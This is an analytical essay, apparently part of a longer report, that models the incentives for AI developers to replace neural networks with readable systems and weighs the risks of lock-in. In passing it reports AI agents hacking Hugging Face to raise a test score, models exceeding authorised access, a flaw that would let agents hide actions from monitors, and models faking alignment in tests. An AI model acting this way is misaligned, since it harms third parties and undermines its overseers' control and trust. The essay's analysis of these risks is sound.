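| | B switches | B stays with neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| A switches | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A stays with neural networks | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Two competing developers could each switch from deep learning to selling systems that people can check. If both do, neither falls behind. If only one does, it loses its customers to the other. If neither does, they continue today's race with its dangers.

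A does better by staying, whatever B does. If B switches, A gets 4 by staying and 3 by switching. If B stays, A gets 1 by staying and 0 by switching. B faces the same choice, so both stay and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had switched. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios used in the headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Promising to switch doesn't help, because each developer would gain 1 by breaking the promise.

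A private benefit could lead developers to switch without an agreement. Suppose a readable system is worth an extra d to whoever uses it, perhaps because it costs less to run. A developer then gets 3 + d by switching and 4 by staying if the other developer switches, or d by switching and 1 by staying if the other doesn't. Switching is better in both cases when d is more than 1. A fine of more than 1 for staying would have the same effect.

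### When a promise is enough

Now suppose each developer gets 4 if both switch, and a developer that stays while the other switches gets only 3. This would be realistic if the developers themselves fear the dangers, or if racing costs them more than it earns.

| | B switches | B stays with neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| A switches | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A stays with neural networks | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

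A wants to do whatever B does. Let p be the probability A assigns to B switching. A's expected payoff is 4p from switching and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from staying, so A should switch if p is more than one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game. If inspections raise p from 40 to 90 per cent, A switches without any fine or subsidy. In the first game, the expected payoffs are 3p from switching and 1 + 3p from staying, so A would stay even if it were certain that B would switch.

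Assurance is harder to get with more rivals. If one developer that stays with deep learning can spoil the result for everyone, A has to believe that all the others will switch. If each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise to switch, the chance that they all do is 53 per cent with six rivals and 48 per cent with seven.

Inspections can also work in the first game if the developers face the same choice every month. Suppose A switches, but returns to neural networks for good if it discovers that B has cheated. B gets 3 a month by keeping the agreement. If it cheats, it gets 4 a month until A finds out and 1 a month afterwards. If the race has a chance δ of continuing each month, and A takes m months to find out, B gains nothing by cheating as long as δᵐ is at least 1/3. With δ = 0.9, A has to find out within ten months. But this relies on B caring about the later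 months, and a developer that expects to win the race in less than ten months has little reason to worry about being caught.

It's unclear which table describes the real companies. In July 2026, 1,386 of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI development. It says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which is true in both tables. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so too. A player in the assurance game would do this, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma might also say it would, because it would gain if the others slowed down.

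A financial argument supports the more hopeful table. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, thinks slowing down would be good for the AI companies themselves because each new model costs so much more than the last. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposes a slowdown. However, both men are discussing building neural networks more slowly, which costs a company much less than giving them up.

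### Safety as the price of speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of n teams chooses a level of safety s anywhere between 0 and 1, instead of choosing between two options. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest skill minus safety builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

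Suppose nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

s·e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e·n)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, it is 80 per cent. With two teams that mind losing half as much, it is zero.

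Knowing more about each other can make the teams less safe. For two teams with e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Importance of skill, μ | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the race model, a leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead, which complicates the case for verification. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI has promised to publish the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well they predict text, as a step towards shared limits. Perplexity measures capability, so without an agreement, publishing it could make a close race more dangerous. An inspector who confirms that a rival is following its safety rules provides a different kind of information.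 The race model leaves this out because its teams cannot make agreements or respond to each other's precautions.

A higher μ always makes the race safer, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues suggest directing research towards technologies that raise μ. Verified code is one only if developers gain nothing by skipping the proof. Skipping it lets them release the program sooner, which still rewards risk-taking, unless customers' computers refuse to run code without a proof, as in Necula's proof-carrying code.

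The model also assumes that the first AI wins everything. Today's companies overtake each other every few months, so one that is somewhat cautious can still catch up. If AI systems begin to build their own successors with little human help, a short lead could become permanent, which would make the assumption much more realistic.

### Revenue and lost skills

Companies are also reluctant to switch because the networks earn money and do much of the companies' work. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. In November the company raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors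 and reduce its revenue, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) that the share of US firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, measured by the same Census question. AI companies rely on their own products much more than their customers do. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. If Anthropic switched off its neural networks, it would lose most of its capacity to write code, including code for a replacement.

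*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes what might happen if this kind of reliance spread through society. It argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe without a sudden takeover or hostile machines, because ordinary incentives would slowly erode people's influence over the economy, culture and government. Institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI does more of the work, that need shrinks, and people lose the means to insist on changes.

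This could happen on a small scale at an insurance company that gives the work of its 100 claims handlers to a neural network. If a fifth of the remaining handlers leave each year and the company doesn't replace them, about 33 are left after five years. If the company then withdrew the network, about two-thirds of its claims would have nobody to handle them until it had hired and trained new staff. The company would also be reluctant to withdraw the network if it had used the savings to lower its prices, because customers would leave if prices rose again.

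This makes it hard to return to human labour, but a readable program could replace the network without bringing back the handlers, so a company can depend on automation without depending on deep learning. Losing skilled staff also matters because experienced handlers are the people who could write a specification for the program and notice its bad decisions. A company that waits until they have gone may have to rely on the network to judge its replacement. Switching is easiest early, when the network's advantages are still new and the company has less reason to consider leaving.

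A readable replacement also wouldn't remove the main worry in *Gradual Disempowerment*, since it would displace just as many workers. It would help more narrowly, by letting a court or regulator read the rules and order the company to change one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The same assumption underlies the claim that AI developers will never slow down, and the events of 2026 provide some evidence about it.

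### What developers did in 2026

In February, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, and dropped a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

Attitudes changed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the attack had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI said it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused for several weeks its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks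 in which models learn by trial and error.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a general slowdown on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that companies give independent evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and companies jointly limit the pace of development, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that day.

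Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained unauthorised internet access. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

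Two months later, Anthropic delayed its next model without an incident to prompt it. It moved the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. The company also promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it to make future models more capable.

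So developers do slow down, sometimes alone, although the first game predicts they never would. The game probably fails here because it treats slowing down as pure sacrifice. A company whose agents have just attacked another firm has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits, lost customers and new laws. A short pause also does little harm to a company that is ahead. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, but the company and its customers survived it. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, but Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the cause is hard to identify.

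The case in which a developer gave up the most may be one that Anthropic hardly publicised at the time. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

But the pauses were short and hard to check. The blog Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training or will see the new one. It also notes that the company kept releasing products, including two new models in November. Smaller research projects also continued during the delay, according to UA.News, which cites the notes to Amodei's second essay.

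Embedded evaluators could solve part of the verification problem. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry. Six companies signed the accord in September, but it is voluntary and has no legal force. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, The Straits Times reports. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not confirmed this.

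The companies can't simply sign a contract to slow down together, because competition law often forbids rivals to restrict what they produce. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that AI companies fear attention from regulators even if they cooperate on safety. *Coordinated Pausing* sets out four schemes, in which developers stop after a model shows dangerous capabilities:

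- They pause voluntarily under public pressure.
- They agree in advance on when to pause.
- They hire the same auditor and all pause if any of their models fails.
- The law requires them to test their models and pause.

An agreement or a shared auditor would give each company the assurance it needs in the second game, but either one raises the competition problem. A legal requirement avoids that problem and would also work in the first game if the penalties were large enough.

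### What the pauses paid for

These announcements were about making the next neural network safer to build, not about replacing neural networks. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and plans to move more than 100 others, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. OpenAI used its September pause to strengthen its defences and had teams of agents try to break out. Amodei argues that today's models offer an almost endless supply of lessons about how to build AI well, and that slowing down for a year or two would give researchers time to use them. Anthropic still plans to start training its next neural network in January.

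This isn't surprising for delays of a few weeks. A hundred people working for six weeks provide about 12 person-years, roughly half of what the small seL4 kernel took. UA.News reports that Anthropic is also gradually replacing other companies' software with its own. Of the measures, this comes closest to building a replacement, but the software being replaced is conventional code.

The rules companies now propose might help readable systems more than the pauses did. Amodei wants a law that would stop developers from using a much more capable model to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work. If rewriting networks as readable programs counted as safety work, it would be one of the few research projects that could use the newest model straight away. Safety work would be hard to separate from capability work, though, because a readable system that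 outperformed the network would also advance capability. Tech Trenches objects that under Anthropic's own 14-day rule, the company decides where that boundary lies.

Similarly, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI can surpass people, which would rise as safety methods improve. The first limit would depend on whether people can still oversee what the models do, and the proposed standards would allow different technical approaches. A system that people can read would meet this test more easily. But OpenAI mainly measures capability by perplexity, which might not apply to a readable system that doesn't predict text. Diario TI notes that the proposal also doesn't specify who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

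### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, the successor to its *AI 2027* scenario, is the most detailed proposal that leaves room for a different kind of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the plan, describes an agreement in which the United States and China put nearly all AI chips into data centres that both countries can inspect. The planners estimate they could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Both countries would then raise the permitted level of AI capability together and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. They would use AI systems at that level to work on safety for up to a decade.

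The agreement would reassure each side that the other was complying, and it would also reduce what a cheat could gain. A country that secretly kept the remaining 1.5 per cent of chips would have about one sixty-fifth as much computing power as the supervised data centres. The planners calculate that it would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This would lower the payoff for staying alone in the first table from 4 to perhaps 2, so a player who expected the other to switch would want to switch too.

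In the best case, the researchers would replace today's neural networks with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it follows human wishes or at least accepts correction. This is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want, with governments providing the motive that companies lack. But the plan could go ahead with neural networks if nobody found anything better. It also relies on having most of the research done, under safeguards, by AI systems that people don't fully trust.

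The planners make the very demanding assumption that the US government chooses wisely throughout, while other countries act in their own interests. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that international agreements often break down, citing the Iran nuclear agreement, which lasted barely two years. Cheaper chips and better methods would also make cheating easier over time, so the researchers would have a decade or two at most.

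Amodei thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland (2026), replying for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the US to pause AI research now, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. They disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, the US can slow down alone without losing its lead, but researchers would have little chance to develop a new paradigm in that time.

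The blogger thezvi makes a related criticism of Anthropic's strategy in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice, attracts better recruits as a result, and so pressures its competitors to copy it. He accepts that this works better for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi concludes that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top. But the recruiting effect could help readable systems. If talented engineers preferred to work for companies that built them, that would be part of the private benefit d, and no treaty would be necessary.

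### Winning customers without an agreement

Readable systems could also win on price, speed, security or legal liability.

Building a program is now cheap if its behaviour is easy to test. According to *Import AI 467*, a newsletter by Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, an AI model rebuilt the 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit for $251. The model could run the original program but not read its code, much as a developer can query a network without understanding its weights. AI models rebuilt 17 of the 25 programs in that test perfectly. But each of those programs gives definite answers that a replacement can match, which a chatbot does not.

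Running costs could favour programs even more. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Clark cites, thinks that as AI becomes more capable, computing power could become more than ten times as expensive. A chip that could do the work of a human software engineer would be worth over $250,000 a year in rent, about 15 times the current price. In the earlier example, a network cost $1.00 per thousand requests, with 60 cents for chips, and a program cost 50 cents. If chips became ten times as expensive, the network would cost $6.40. The program's cost would rise much less if it needed only ordinary processors. Companies would then have a strong reason to replace networks with programs for routine jobs such as sorting invoices.

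The same rise in chip prices would make general-purpose networks harder to displace. Chips would become that expensive only because running networks on them could earn that much, so their owners would have more to lose by switching. Higher prices are therefore likely to push neural networks out of narrow, repetitive jobs and into difficult ones.

**Speed.** The simple paddle rule for Pong chose each move in 11 microseconds. That speed is useful in a machine that has to react quickly or a network switch that handles millions of messages a second. It matters little to someone waiting for legal advice, who would rather have a better answer than a faster one.

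**Security.** A language model that reads an email can mistake text in it for an instruction, so an attacker may be able to take control by sending a message. A program that only looks for an order number can't make this mistake, and this advantage should grow as AI gets better at finding weaknesses. Conventional code can still be unsafe even when people can read it. During its defence tests, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression program, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's computers. Verified code should therefore have the strongest security case. Banks and power grid operators already have good reasons to pay for it, particularly for the parts of their systems that decide who may do what. This would often mean replacing old code, or putting verified code around a network that stays in use.

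**Liability.** Suppose each wrongful decision that reaches court costs a lender $50,000. If a network causes ten such cases a year and a readable program causes one, switching saves $450,000 a year. The lender can also use the program in its defense by showing which rule it applied. US lenders already have to give applicants the main reasons for refusing credit. However, a readable program can also help the person suing, since a discriminatory rule in plain code is much easier to prove than a bias spread over millions of weights. A company that suspects its system has faults might therefore prefer one that nobody can read. Courts could remove that incentive by holding companies responsible for harm whether or not the victim can explain how the system caused it. Amodei's proposed law would leave companies' existing liability in place, according to Diario TI, but it would not add this rule.

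Liability is weakest for the largest harms, and if an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Amodei worries that a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If a company puts the yearly chance of causing $300 billion of damage at one in a thousand, its expected liability is $300 million a year, less than half a per cent of Anthropic's reported annualised revenue. A smaller company would go bankrupt long before paying $300 billion, so it would have even less reason to count the full amount.

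## Whether a temporary lock-in matters if the danger comes first

The timing of a lock-in relative to the danger may matter more than its length. A ten-year lock-in does little lasting damage if nothing irreversible happens before it ends, but it could be a disaster if neural networks become dangerous early in the decade and their replacements arrive late.

### Three dates

The *danger date* is when AI becomes able to cause irreversible harm, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. The *building date* is when AI becomes able to build a readable or verified replacement for the dangerous systems. The *adoption date* is when people have switched from the dangerous systems to the replacement.

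The dangerous period is the time in which AI could cause irreversible harm and nobody has a reliable safeguard. If replacing deep learning with readable systems is the only safeguard, the period starts when AI becomes capable of such harm and ends when those systems take over. If AI became capable of causing a catastrophe in 2028 and readable systems took over in 2034, the period would last six years. If they took over before AI became that capable, there would be no dangerous period.

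The building date has to come well before the danger date for this to happen, because adoption takes time. An AI model translated Bun into Rust in 11 days, but after nine weeks the new version was still available only as a preview. A replacement for a major AI system would need much more testing, and probably new laws.

The date when AI can build a replacement for deep learning also differs by task. It has already passed for Google's job scheduler, which now uses a readable function written by AI, but not for general chatbots. The most general systems are the most likely to cause irreversible harm and the hardest to replace.

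### Why AI may be dangerous before it can build a replacement

Tegmark and Omohundro concede that a neural network may have to reach the level of AGI before it can write all its own knowledge as code, and some researchers think that would be too late. They also say an AGI could probably break into computers as well as the best human hackers, and could manipulate people too. So a model able to write its own replacement would already have several of the abilities that made replacing it urgent.

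The concession is about converting *all* of a network's knowledge, so it is a serious problem for replacing a chatbot but not for replacing a network that sorts invoices.

Tegmark and Omohundro's other route to verified code, in which a separate AI examines the network's weights, would help if that AI could be much less capable than the network. In 2023, they were optimistic about this route because interpretability research was moving quickly, although people still did most of it by hand. It has so far worked only for small networks, so it hasn't brought the building date forward for large models.

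Carlsmith thinks any AI capable of escaping human control could also do safety research as well as the best human experts. If he is right, an AI that could escape would be good enough to start work on a replacement, which suggests a smaller gap. But people could also deliberately use AI to cause irreversible harm. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a virus and then hire a laboratory to make it. An AI could be good enough at biology for this without being able to design its own replacement, so the danger date for misuse could come years before the building date.

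Cybersecurity gives an early sign that the danger could come first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on its Astra model on 7 August, after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities under the company's own risk rules. By then, nobody had rewritten even a small general-purpose language model as readable code. 7 August wasn't the danger date, because victims of a cyberattack can usually rebuild their systems, but the case does show that a dangerous skill can develop early when success is easy to test. It is easy to check whether a hacking attempt got into a computer, and much harder to tell whether a readable program has captured everything valuable in a chatbot.

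### What each year of delay costs

Let h be the chance of an irreversible disaster in each year of the dangerous period. If h stays the same, the chance of a disaster within t years is

1 − (1 − h)ᵗ

If the annual risk h is 5 per cent, the total risk is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 per cent, over two years and 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26.5 per cent, over six. The extra four years of lock-in therefore add about 16.7 percentage points of risk, even though the lock-in ends in both cases.

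Nobody has measured h, and the 5 per cent is only an illustration. At 0.1 per cent a year, the risk over the six years is 0.6 per cent, and the ordinary costs of switching might well matter more. People who agree about how long deep learning will last can therefore disagree about whether this is a problem.

The risk may also change over time:

| Assumption about the risk | Two-year dangerous period | Six-year dangerous period |
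|---|---|---|
| 5% every year | 10% | 26% |
| 2% in the first year, doubling every year | 6% | 82% |
| 5% in the first year, halving every year | 7% | 10% |
| 15% on the danger date, none afterwards | 15% | 15% |

The risk would rise if capability kept growing faster than safeguards. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that the speed of AI progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In the second row of the table, the risk is 27 per cent over the first four years and 82 per cent over all six. If developers stopped increasing capability after the second year, and the risk stayed at 4 per cent a year, the six-year total would be 20 per cent. Under this assumption, pausing capability growth reduces the risk far more than finishing the replacement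 a few months sooner.

In the third row, people get better at controlling neural networks over time, so the early years are the most dangerous. A replacement that arrives after six years removes very little of the total risk.

In the fourth row, the risk is concentrated at one moment. For example, the greatest danger might come the first time a developer runs an AI that could escape, before anyone has learned how to contain one. A replacement prevents all of this risk if it is in use before then, and none of it if it arrives later, whether by a month or by ten years.

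Shortening the dangerous period can also be a mistake. Suppose the risk of disaster is 5 per cent a year, and a developer could cut the period from three years to two by skipping a year of testing. This would lower the total risk by about 4.5 percentage points. If skipping the tests raises the chance that the replacement itself causes a disaster by more than that, the developer should keep testing.

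Partial replacements can reduce the risk before a full one exists. If the verified locks that Tegmark and Omohundro want for nuclear weapons and biological laboratories cut the yearly risk from 5 to 2.5 per cent, the risk over six years would fall from 26 to 14 per cent. The locks' specifications could be fairly narrow, so their building date should come much earlier than a verified chatbot's. Tegmark and Omohundro would next protect the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. Controlling the chips and factories could limit how fast the most advanced AI improves, which would postpone the danger date.

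### How quickly AI is taking over AI research

There is no direct measure of any of the three dates. The nearest evidence is about how much of AI research AI systems can already do, since the same skills would help build both more dangerous networks and their replacements.

Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. In February the figure was under 1 per cent. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated the trend and estimated that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. thezvi quotes this estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential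 RSI in 2027* and thinks progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) But the forecast rests on only six months of data, and the last parts of a job are often the hardest to automate.

METR had more independent access, with its staff spending 11 weeks at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate is only 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers, and METR guesses that AI is responsible for about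 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

Anthropic employees who use its best internal model rate themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Self-reports like this can be far too high. But even if it is accurate, it fits with a company that moves only twice as fast. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half alone, the overall speed would be

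1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

times the original. The unaccelerated half probably includes choosing what to work on and judging whether an idea is any good, which is also the kind of work that designing a new paradigm needs most. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it soon might, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

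OpenAI's numbers show a smaller change in the overall pace. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is about 17 per cent faster than the 14 points a year that the research organisation Epoch AI gives for the field since late 2024. Both figures appear in iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

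OpenAI also reported in November how often its agents finish real research tasks without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, success fell by 11 points when the tasks became twice as long. If it fell by another 11 points for tasks of 8–16 hours, the agents would complete 24 per cent of those, about the same as their March success rate on tasks of 2–4 hours. The length of task they can manage would then have doubled twice in seven months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project estimated a similar rate in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement may come from researchers giving the agents more suitable tasks. Success also ranged by type of work from 79 per cent for monitoring a training run to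 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

If the length of tasks that AI can do reliably doubles every four months, it would grow from about three hours to about 12,000 hours after 12 doublings, or four years. That is six person-years, Heiser's estimate for repeating the verification of the seL4 kernel. On this projection, AI could reliably verify a kernel by around the end of 2030. The projection is weak because it extrapolates twelve doublings from two and assumes one agent does the whole job. Sumner's agents did about three person-years of work on Bun in May 2026 by dividing it up and checking it against tests. The projection is more relevant to jobs that are harder to divide or test, such as deciding what a readable chatbot should consist of.

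OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports much later dates for AGI. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, in 2047. The institute counts an AI as AGI only if it outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. An AI could design a virus, or write a verified replacement for many neural networks, long before it met that standard. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its experts are substantially underestimating progress.

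If the institute's panel is right, researchers might have two decades to develop replacements at an ordinary pace, and many could be in use before the danger date. But if Todd's extrapolation is right, the danger date might be only a year or two away, less time than most companies need to approve and install a major new system.

### Why faster research doesn't close the gap

Automated research would speed up the replacement, but it would also bring the danger date forward, and some of the work of adoption wouldn't get faster. Suppose that, at the present pace of research, dangerous AI is four years away and the ability to build a replacement is five years away. Testing, legal approval and moving customers across then take another two years, which AI can't shorten. All times below are in years from now, except in the last column, which counts progress in years of research at the present pace.

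| Speed of research | Danger date | Building date | Adoption date | Dangerous period | Progress in dangerous abilities during that period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present pace | 4 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Twice as fast | 2 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Ten times as fast | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 21 |
| Ten times for dangerous abilities, twice for replacements | 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 41 |

Making research ten times faster shortens the dangerous period by less than a year, because adoption still takes two years. It also cuts the time people have to prepare before the danger date from four years to about five months. Capability grows seven times as much during the dangerous period, so if the yearly risk rises with capability, the shorter period could be more dangerous than the longer one.

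The last row covers the case where AI speeds up capability research more than safety research. Lermen expects this because capability is easier to score than safety, and METR's doubling was also measured on well-specified tasks. The period would then be longer than with no automation.

The table assumes that capability keeps growing after the danger date. If developers stopped increasing it at that point and used their AI researchers only on replacements, tenfold research would be a great advantage. That depends on how computing power is used during the pause. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, the computing power that researchers used for training experiments with models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. According to OpenAI, other models took up about 85 per cent of what this freed. A rule that reserved some of this computing power for readable replacements would bring the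 building date forward while the pause delayed the danger date.

### Racing ahead to get help from AI

One possible response is to build more capable AI quickly because it could help make AI safe. OpenAI gives a version of this argument for its own research, saying that an automated AI researcher could also do safety or alignment research. It adds that it can't assume safety will keep pace, and that a useful research system is not a reason to pursue rapid self-improvement.

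Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the idea completely on the website of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, they recommend against the entire current approach to AI, in which developers grow systems they hardly understand. They don't want to return to the hand-written AI of the 1950s to 1990s either, which they think failed for obvious reasons. They see no reason in principle why people couldn't build a safe superintelligence with a much better understanding and a different set of formal tools. This goal is quite close to that of the replacement argument, but they don't accept building stronger neural networks as a way to reach it.

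Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that people already have plenty to study. Nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened its users in 2023, or why some models have pretended in tests to accept their developers' aims. They think understanding such cases would occupy researchers for decades. In 2015, a company could at least claim that it needed better AI to have something to study, but they think that claim is much weaker now.

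This is a strong reply to anyone who wants a more capable model only to study it. It is weaker against someone who wants the model as a worker, because today's models may not be able to write a readable replacement and a better one might. The answer then depends on how much the extra capability helps before the danger date, and on whether the developer can stop there. Decades of study are also available only if the whole industry stops, because the danger date still arrives if one company stops and its rivals continue.

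**Using today's AI in the time that remains.** A more cautious plan is to use AI that can help but can't yet cause a catastrophe. Developers would use their existing models, rather than building stronger ones, to decompile networks, write specifications and verify the software that protects power grids and laboratories. This plan fits Yudkowsky and Soares's advice better than it might seem, since it needs no new models, but they would doubt that people can judge the harder parts of the work.

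The plan requires that AI be able to build at least some useful replacements before it becomes dangerous, and that people be willing to spend the available time on them. OpenAI suggests in *AI progress and recommendations* that studying safety could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI approaches the ability to improve itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes the industry will slow down, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. But if the industry waits to slow down until its systems can almost improve themselves, it will have used up most of the time in which weaker systems could help.

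The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes worries that language models will be replaced by a different paradigm, in which systems rely much more on reinforcement learning and could become ruthless in pursuing rewards. The lock-in to today's networks would end, but their replacements would be harder to trust. The reply to Byrnes is that if language models help invent this paradigm, people can also use them to help make it safe. Language models would be powerful and still relatively manageable, so people would be better prepared than if they faced the new systems alone.

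Byrnes answers that he expects people to discover the next paradigm, with language models only as useful tools. He also thinks capable workers aren't enough, because the world already has many brilliant people who could do safety research on reinforcement learning, and nearly all of them do something else. He roughly guesses that making such systems more powerful gets about a thousand times as much money and effort as making them safe, and he sees no reason AI workers would receive different assignments.

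If AI multiplied all research by 100 and the ratio stayed at a thousand to one, safety research and its competitor would each get 100 times as much work as before. That would help a great deal if the replacement needed a fixed amount of work, but not if safety had to keep up with capability step by step, as it does when people try to control each new model. The original verification of seL4 took about 25 person-years, and other people writing unsafe software didn't increase that number. A finished proof also stays valid when AI improves, as long as its assumptions remain true. Byrnes's objection therefore seems weaker for verified locks on dangerous facilities and stronger for supervising a new kind of AI that keeps changing.

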